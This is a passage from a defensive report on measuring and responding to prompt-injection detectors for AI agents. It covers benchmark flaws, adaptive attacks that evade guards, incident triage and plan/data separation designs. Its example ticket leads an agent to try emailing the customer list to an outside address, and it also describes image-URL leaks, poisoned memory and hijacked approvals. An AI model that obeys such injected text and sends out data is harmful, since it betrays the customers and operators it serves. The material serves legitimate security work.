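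Fomin also ran some widely used guards on the same collection:

| Guard | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama as a judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |

*When Benchmarks Lie* describes these in its abstract as attacks targeting agents, but its full results put attacks that come with tool definitions in a separate group. The first two guards can't process those attacks, and the judge caught 21.5% of them. The judge's 7.1% also depends heavily on its prompt. In a further test with four prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, while flagging between 1.4% and 18.9% of harmless texts. These figures are a good reason to test a guard before buying it, but they don't show the best a judge can do.

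*PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found a similar problem. Defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

### When the conversation gives the answer away

A detector can also score well because attacks arrive at a predictable point in the test. Kale and Vishwanath studied probes on six open models in AgentDojo. The usual test compares the moment just after an agent reads an injection with earlier or later moments in attacked sessions, when the agent has often read less text.

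This is why a baseline using only conversation statistics can reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. It used four numbers about the position in the conversation and three about the length of the text, but not the words or the model's activations. Standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the usual test could barely distinguish them from this baseline.

Matched comparisons correct this by changing only the text at a given moment in a task. A *clean twin* is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A *look-alike* keeps the injection's formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. The baseline's AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75 against clean twins and to between 0.59 and 0.65 against look-alikes.

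The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of text at their default threshold. The figures are medians over the six models and come from applications that the training data also covered.

| Text | Should it be flagged? | Standard probe | Probe trained with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's request in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | No | 98% | 11% |
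| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 33% |

Training on clean twins and look-alikes removed most of the false alarms. The share of successful attacks caught rose from 79% to 95%, but most of that gain came from using a different classifier. The new probe was less sensitive in applications it hadn't seen, where it flagged 58% of the plain-text requests, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

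For ticket A, the clean twin would be the same ticket without the request for the customer list. A look-alike could mention the quarterly audit just as politely but say only that its date had moved. If the detector flags all three tickets, it is probably reacting to the ticket form or the subject of audits.

The combined score needs the same check, because staged attacks may also differ from harmless sessions in length or number of tool calls. A baseline that uses only lengths and positions is easy to build and shows how much of the result those features could explain.

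### How many harmless sessions a low rate requires

Suppose the shop wants to claim a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless sessions is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1%, this falls to 5% at about 3,000 sessions. A test with 3,000 harmless sessions and no false alarms therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. Every false alarm raises the number required:

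| False alarms in the test | Harmless sessions needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Even a good detector can easily fail the smallest test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 sessions without a false alarm, but a 57% chance of raising at most five in 10,500 sessions. The team should choose the number of sessions before it starts, because adding sessions until the result looks good makes the confidence figure meaningless.

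By the same arithmetic, many published tests are too small to support a claim of a 0.1% false-positive rate. The smaller version of PromptGuard2 flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, which supports a rate below about 0.9% per output. Those outputs came from only 97 tasks, so they weren't fully independent. For the same reason, running one task a hundred times is a poor substitute for running a hundred different tasks.

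Real traffic is the best source of harmless sessions. An analyst only has to read the sessions the detector flags and remove any real attacks. Attacks the detector missed stay in the total, but they are usually too few to change the false-positive rate. A shop with 1,000 sessions a month would need three months to collect 3,000.

A company with 100,000 sessions a day could collect that many in under an hour, though it should spread them over a few weeks to include different kinds of work. A rate of 0.1% would give it about 100 false alarms a day. If it wants only two a day, it needs a rate of 0.002%, and supporting that claim takes at least 150,000 harmless sessions.

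### Reporting the result

The main figure should be the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate the team can accept. PromptGuard caught only 9.4% of attacks in Jacob and colleagues' benchmark when they limited the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The team should set the threshold using the agent's own traffic. Kale and Vishwanath tested a simple text filter on applications that weren't in its training data. It caught 38% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the training applications, and 87% with one set on normal traffic from the application being tested.

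The shop's managers can't judge from the rate alone how much work the detector will interrupt. They also need the share of harmless tasks it would stop and the number of alerts a day. Liu's count of tasks with at least one false alarm suits a content scorer that blocks every output it flags. For the combined detector, the team should count only the harmless sessions it stops, and separately report the sessions it sends for review.

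Every rate needs a confidence interval because attack samples are usually small. If the detector catches 70 of 100 independent attacks, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 78%. When several sessions share a task or an attack, the team can use a bootstrap. This method draws whole tasks at random many times, with repeats, recalculates the rate for each draw, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Kale and Vishwanath resampled both user tasks and attacker tasks this way. Their probe caught 92% of successful attacks on one model, but the interval ran from 59% to 100%.

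### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack doesn't change in response to the detector, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence, changes the attack and tries again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Some were defences against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's own safety rules. The attacks came from several automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

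Four of the defences were detectors that score text. Automated attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against PromptGuard, ProtectAI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacking software received the detector's score after each attempt, and the shop would never give customers that score. But human attackers also succeeded, including some who received little feedback. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business, as ticket A does, so a detector would have had to flag far more harmless text to catch them.

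Another defence in the study, MELON, reruns the agent with a different request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. AttriGuard and AgentSentry use a similar idea. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. Evidence from rerunning a step therefore needs to be tested separately against attackers who know how the method works and adapt to it.

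Other researchers have found the same pattern, though with varying success rates. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks, including PIGuard and MELON, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones on a small Qwen model. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on every model tested, but new attacks succeeded against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones.

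These results mainly concern the content score. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested rely on prompts, training, text filters or hidden checks, not on source labels and denied requests. *AutoDojo* gives some reason to expect those two signals to resist attacks better. It covers ROPE and CaMeL, which track where data came from and restrict what the agent may do with it. Rewording an attack doesn't get past such systems if their policies are correct. The same should be true of the shop's rule against sending customer data outside the company.

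The rule for stopping a session requires all three signals, so an attacker has to defeat only one, and the easiest way is probably to keep the content score low. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that independent signals help because an attacker has to evade all of them at once, but that holds when any one signal can raise an alert. The review tier covers part of this gap because it accepts a low content score when an argument in the refused request matches untrusted text. Attacks that use only permitted tools avoid both tiers. Adding more content detectors won't fix this, and Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of guardrails.

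The shop can run a modest adaptive test of its own. Someone who knows the rules, the labels and the scorer tries to attack the system in the sandbox for a fixed time, perhaps a week, and records every attempt and its outcome. They should also note which signal failed in each successful attack, so the team knows whether to change the scorer, the labels or the policy. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence. On a selected set of cases, their testers together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for automated search.

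A test with fixed attacks is still useful. If the detector misses known attacks, the team can reject it without further work. The test can also show that an update has broken something, and a good result is fair evidence that the detector will catch copied attacks, which are common on the public web. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so it remains valid as long as the traffic stays similar. The true-positive rate is best read as an upper limit, because an attacker who adapts will evade the detector more often than the fixed attacks did.

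### Acceptance checklist

Before accepting the detector, the team should switch off each signal in turn and run the test again. In the earlier invented example, with 100,000 sessions a day and 20 attacks, the results would be:

| Signals in use | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 8.4 |
| No source label | 5 | 8.4 |
| No content score | 200 | 12 |
| No denied request | 400 | 14 |

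The source label contributes least here, and switching it off in the shop's ticket queue would change nothing. If a signal makes no difference where the team expected it to, the usual causes are a missing label, a threshold that no text reaches, or a log that doesn't record refusals.

The team should agree on the pass marks before it sees any results. It can accept the detector if all of these are true:

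1. The harmless sessions come from real traffic, and there are enough of them to support the claimed false-positive rate.
2. The harmless set includes real security text and tickets like B, with separate results for each channel.
3. Each attack has a clean twin and a look-alike, and the detector seldom flags either.
4. The attacked sessions ran through the production policy layer, and the results separate real compliance from staged requests.
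5. The test data are newer than the tuning data and include an attack family that nobody used for tuning.
6. A baseline that sees only lengths and positions does much worse than the detector.
7. The results give the true-positive rate at the chosen false-positive rate, the harmless tasks stopped and the alerts per day, all with intervals.
8. Switching off each signal changes the results, or the team can explain why it doesn't.
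9. Someone who knows the detector has spent the agreed time attacking it, and the team has decided what to do about each attack that got through.

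## Handling alerts and guarding against what the detector misses

The detector raised an alert for Ticket A because the policy layer denied the agent's request to send an email to a recipient who appears in the ticket. The ticket scored only 0.3 for instruction-like content, so the alert goes to the review queue, and the agent's session may still be running when an analyst opens the alert.

### Triage

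The analyst needs to see three things side by side:

| Employee's request | Passage from ticket A | Refused call |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's support tickets | Mentions a quarterly audit and asks for the customer list at an outside "audit" address | send_email to that address, with the customer list attached |

The screen should show the passage as plain text, with working links removed and invisible characters made visible. If a language model prepares the alert, it also reads ticket A and could follow the instructions in it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) warns that attackers can target AI tools used in an investigation, and suggests running those tools in a sandbox.

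According to the log, the agent received the ticket's text, which establishes exposure. To establish compliance, the analyst checks whether the refused call matches the instruction in the passage and whether the employee's request could explain it. Here the recipient and the attachment match the ticket, and writing a summary doesn't require sending an email, so the analyst records compliance. If the agent had tried to email the summary to the wrong colleague, the analyst would record only exposure and look for another cause. A refused attempt to cancel the order in ticket B would also match its ticket, but the customer wanted her own order cancelled, so the analyst would close that alert as harmless.

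The writer of ticket A may be a real auditor who doesn't know the procedure. Someone can check with the finance department, using contact details the shop already has rather than those in the ticket. The first response is the same either way, because the agent tried to send data that nobody at the shop had asked it to.

The analyst then checks what succeeded before the denial. In the invented log, the agent attached a customer list, but there is no record of a call to fetch one. Either the agent named a file it didn't have, or the log is incomplete, and the analyst needs to find out which.

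After the denial, the agent may have tried another address, changed a customer record or saved a note to its memory. It may also have leaked data through the summary. In a July 2025 post, Microsoft describes injections that make a model output an image whose web address contains the user's data. The browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image, and no tool request appears in the log.

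Older refusals are worth checking too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises live monitoring of failed tool calls because they may come from an attacker refining an attack, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Several tickets with slightly different wording and the same "audit" address would fit that pattern.

### Response

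The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying evidence before containment, while Microsoft's incident response guidance puts containment before investigation. The order matters mainly when harm is still under way. The policy layer has already blocked ticket A's email, so the analyst can take a few seconds to copy the evidence. If customer data is leaving the company, the analyst should stop the session first.

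For ticket A, the steps are:

1. Save the session's records, the texts it read and a copy of the agent's memory.
2. Stop the session and cancel any calls waiting for approval, so that nobody approves them later by mistake.
3. Revoke the session's credentials. If the agent could read a password or key that works elsewhere, replace that as well.
4. Quarantine the ticket so that agents can't fetch it but staff still can.
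5. Search for other sessions that read it, using the hash of its text, and for other tickets that contain the "audit" address.
6. Clear any stored memory that came from the ticket.
7. Run the ticket again in the sandbox before restoring the agent's tools.

Software can do most of this for a routine alert. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also suggests switching an agent to read-only tools during an incident, which would let the shop's agent keep summarising tickets.

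The agent's memory needs checking because it outlasts the session. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads every session. It distinguishes injections that end with the session from those that reach stored memory, another agent or data that several agents share. If the shop's agent passed its summary to a second agent that handles refunds, the search in step 5 has to include that agent's sessions.

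The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for poisoned memory includes deleting or relabelling the affected records, and resetting the agent if those records changed how it plans. Its sample playbook for prompt injection fits ticket A less well. It begins with a scan for known attack templates, which ticket A doesn't match. For an injection in a retrieved document, it calls for filtering the document and alerting the security team. It calls for suspending the session only when the injection came from the user's input.

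Microsoft's March 2026 playbook covers a whole organisation rather than a single alert. Its five steps correspond roughly to these parts of the shop's work:

| Microsoft's step | Main content | Closest equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gain visibility | Find the AI tools in use and the sensitive files they touch | A list of agents and their tools |
| Monitor prompt activity | Log interactions and remove hidden text | Session log and content score |
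| Secure access | Restrict tools, devices and files | Policy layer |
| Investigate and respond | Connect AI activity with links and files, then block access or change permissions | Triage and response |
| Continuous oversight | Maintain a list of approved tools, extend monitoring and train users | Tuning and review |

Microsoft's playbook covers AI tools that employees use without approval, which the shop's detector can't detect. The playbook has less detail on response and omits clearing memory and searching for other sessions that read the same text.

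Its example also produces no denied tool request. A finance analyst opens a link to a news article and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The part of the link after the "#" contains an instruction to make the summary highly negative. Browsers don't send that part to the website, but the tool puts the whole link into the model's input. A detector might label the instruction as trusted because the link arrived with the user's request.

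Removing everything after the "#" stops this attack without having to detect it. But Microsoft's claim that hidden instructions then cannot mislead summaries is too strong, because the article itself could contain such instructions. The post gives no measurements.

### Exceptions and rule decay

Suppose the accounts staff use the agent to email a monthly report to the shop's real auditor, and the policy layer refuses each time because the report contains customer names. The auditor's address comes from an email the agent has read, so every refusal raises an alert. An analyst could mute alerts that contain the word "audit", but that would also hide ticket A, and an attacker who guessed the word could add it to any message.

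A safer exception describes the harmless case:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Task and role | Send the monthly report; accounts staff |
| Call | send_email to the auditor's verified address, with no other recipients |
| Attachment | The report generated by the shop's own software |
| Tool version | Hash of send_email's current description |
| Owner and expiry | Head of accounts; 90 days |

The exception hides the alert, but the policy still blocks the email. If the shop wants the agent to send the report, it should change the policy, which would also remove the need for the exception. When people keep renewing an exception, the policy often needs fixing.

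Exceptions need review when tools or job roles change and when new tasks are added. For example, if an update adds a BCC field to send_email, an old exception that checks only the main recipient would also cover an email copied to an attacker. The log already stores a hash of each tool description, so software can detect a change and suspend that tool's exceptions until their owners have checked them.

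A rule can decay without producing an error. Common signs are:

- Analysts close nearly every alert for the same reason.
- Exceptions cover a growing share of refused calls.
- More tool outputs arrive without a source label.
- Typical content scores shift after an update to the detector or the ticket form.
- The policy layer records refusals that never reach the detector.

A lack of alerts is harder to interpret. If a rule normally produces m alerts in a period, and they occur independently, the chance of seeing none is

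e^(−m)

A small shop that expects one alert a month has about a 5% chance of three quiet months in a row, so that silence is suspicious but could be luck. The large company in the earlier example expects 10.4 alerts a day from its strictest rule. It has only about a 0.003% chance of a quiet day, so a day without alerts almost certainly means that something is broken. A small shop can avoid the guesswork by running a staged attack through its production rules every week and checking that the alert arrives.

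### Attacks that raise few or no signals

Some attacks never produce the combination the detector looks for, however well the team tunes it. The controls below limit the damage without having to recognise the attack:

| Attack | Signals it may raise | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A false summary with no tool call | Untrusted source, perhaps a high content score | Links to the original tickets; ordinary code that checks for missing tickets |
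| Misuse of a permitted tool | Untrusted source, perhaps a high content score | Limits on destinations; user confirmation of the exact call |
| A compromised trusted source | Perhaps a denied tool request | Rules that apply to every source; human review of new tools |
| Instructions spread over several documents | Untrusted source, with a low score for each document | A plan that the agent can't change after reading them |

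None of these controls guarantees that a summary is true. A link beside each statement lets the employee check it, and code can list any ticket numbers the summary leaves out. Microsoft uses fixed rules to block known ways for a summary to leak data, such as images and certain untrusted links. The shop could simply display summaries as plain text.

For permitted tools, McKerchar recommends "sealed" endpoints for the most sensitive services. A separate process holds the credentials and makes the network call in a fixed format, and the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters. The shop's mail tool could accept a customer number instead of an email address and look up the address itself, so the agent could not give it the "audit" address from Ticket A. The shop would still need a rule about what emails may contain, because an attacker could open a customer account and ask for other people's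 data. The agent also loses flexibility, since every new service needs its own tool definition.

User confirmation works best when the user approves a specific action. In Outlook, for example, Microsoft's Copilot drafts an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example of approval that is too broad. A user approves a reply, but the approval applies to whichever email the agent sends next. An injected instruction causes the agent to send private data under that approval, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text, an injected email gets through only if it is identical to the approved one.

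People also approve requests without reading them when an agent asks too often. McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person only about rare or irreversible ones.

The source label fails when an attacker takes over a trusted source, such as an employee's account, because text from that account still looks trusted. A rule against sending customer data outside the company still applies, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text. For new tools, McKerchar recommends letting the agent propose a change but requiring a person to review it before it takes effect. Otherwise a single injection could install a tool that remains after the session ends.

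### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Instructions spread over several documents are hard for a content scorer to detect because each piece may look harmless. One defense, used in Shavit's system, is to fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any of the documents. In the dual-LLM pattern, a planning model receives the user's request but never the untrusted text, and a second model reads the text and answers questions about it. An injection can corrupt an answer, but it can't add a step to the plan, regardless of how many documents it is spread over.

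CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans tool calls. A policy engine outside the model then allows or blocks each proposed action. This second check matters because a corrupted answer could still supply the wrong recipient for a planned email. A plan for a summary has no step that sends email, so the text in ticket A could distort the summary but could not cause the customer list to be sent.

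Dongol proves a related result, using software to check each step of the proof. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have. Dongol shows that the agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, a monitor has permanently removed every tool an injection could call.

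Removing a tool can come too late to prevent a leak. Suppose an agent reads an untrusted email, loses its email tool and then reads a secret. The secret is safe, but an injected call made just before the tool was removed could already have sent out something from the agent's memory.

The proof assumes that the agent fixes its plan in advance, that each injection causes only a single call, and that neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys an injection. The result covers leaks but not other harm, such as a cancelled order. A monitor that refuses every call also counts as secure, so a team has to measure separately whether the agent can still do its work.

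If the shop only wants a summary on screen, it could remove send_email before the agent opens the first ticket and lose nothing. But an agent that answers tickets has to send email after reading them, so it would need approval for each exact message.

Tests of such designs look promising. *PlanGuard* (2026) checks an agent's calls against those of an isolated planner and reports that no attack succeeded on the InjecAgent benchmark, with few false alarms. But the benchmark contains known attacks, so new ones might still succeed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) expects a real separation of instructions and data to stop many injections but probably not all. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues for judging these designs by the agent's autonomy as well as by the tasks it completes. For example, a design that interrupts the user for every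 email may be safe but save little work.

Few teams have the option to enable such a design. McKerchar, writing in April 2026 or later, found that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern.

### LivePI's two layers

*LivePI* tests a simpler defence that a team can add around an existing agent. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban ran the agent on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled. Without the defence, the success of the attacks depended heavily on the channel:

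| Channel | Attacks | GPT-5.3-Codex | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 20% | 2–20% |
| Local documents | 50 | 34% | 0–50% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 100% | 50–100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0–20% |
| All | 169 | 27.2% | 10.7–29.6% |

The group-chat result comes partly from a labelling mistake. The agent's software marked tool outputs as data, but it gave messages from everyone in the chat the same role as the owner's instructions when it passed them to the model. A detector that copied those roles would have labelled a stranger's message as user input.

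In the repository attacks, the packages looked legitimate but ran the attacker's code when the agent loaded them. The attacks needed no persuasive text, so a content scorer may find no instruction in the packages. The defence therefore has to limit what the agent may run and what that code can reach.

Before the model reads text, the first layer of the defence searches it for six kinds of pattern, such as requests to ignore instructions or false claims of authority. The second, the policy layer, checks each tool call. With both on, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model tested with the defence.

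If the attacks were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.8% for attacks of the same kind. The researchers wrote some of the rules to catch these attacks and then reran the same attacks, so the result gives little indication of how the defence would do against someone who adapts to it. They also reached zero by counting attacks held for review as stopped, which assumes that the reviewer rejects them.

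The defence interrupted nine harmless calls, or 1% of all harmless calls, in a set of 123 tasks. If each of the nine came from a different task, it interrupted about 7% of the tasks. The researchers expect more interruptions when an agent can access more sensitive resources.

### The dispute over detection

Critics argue that detectors make teams feel safer than they are. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks. It says that recognising malicious text is as hard for these filters as recognising a lie, and that they often lack the necessary context. It also describes an attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for research on the day's emails. McKerchar concludes from the success of adaptive attackers that teams should assume an attacker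 will take over the model and should put their main controls outside it.

Others value detection for the warning and evidence it provides. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls prompt injection a residual risk that no product can fully remove, but the NCSC also recommends keeping detailed logs and responding to failed calls. Microsoft designs its systems assuming that some injections will succeed, and security teams can use its detector's alerts to work out how far an attack reached. McKerchar wants network monitoring alongside restrictions, because restrictions miss new routes and monitoring alone detects an attack too late.

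The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. The critics mostly object to relying on a text detector to block attacks, and the results support them, because adaptive attackers got past most of the detectors researchers tested. But those results provide little evidence about denied tool requests.

Detection plausibly gives useful warning, but hardly any measurements support this. None of these sources measures how much sooner a team with a detector finds an attack, or how much damage that prevents. The claim that detectors give false comfort also lacks direct evidence, since nobody has compared the permissions that teams with and without a detector give their agents.

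For ticket A, the policy layer protects the customer list even if nobody reads the alert, but the ticket stays in the queue and its writer can keep trying other wordings and tools. The alert lets the shop remove the ticket and look for related ones. A month without alerts is weak evidence that no attack occurred, because an attack through permitted tools doesn't raise an alert. The shop should therefore set the agent's permissions as if there were no detector.
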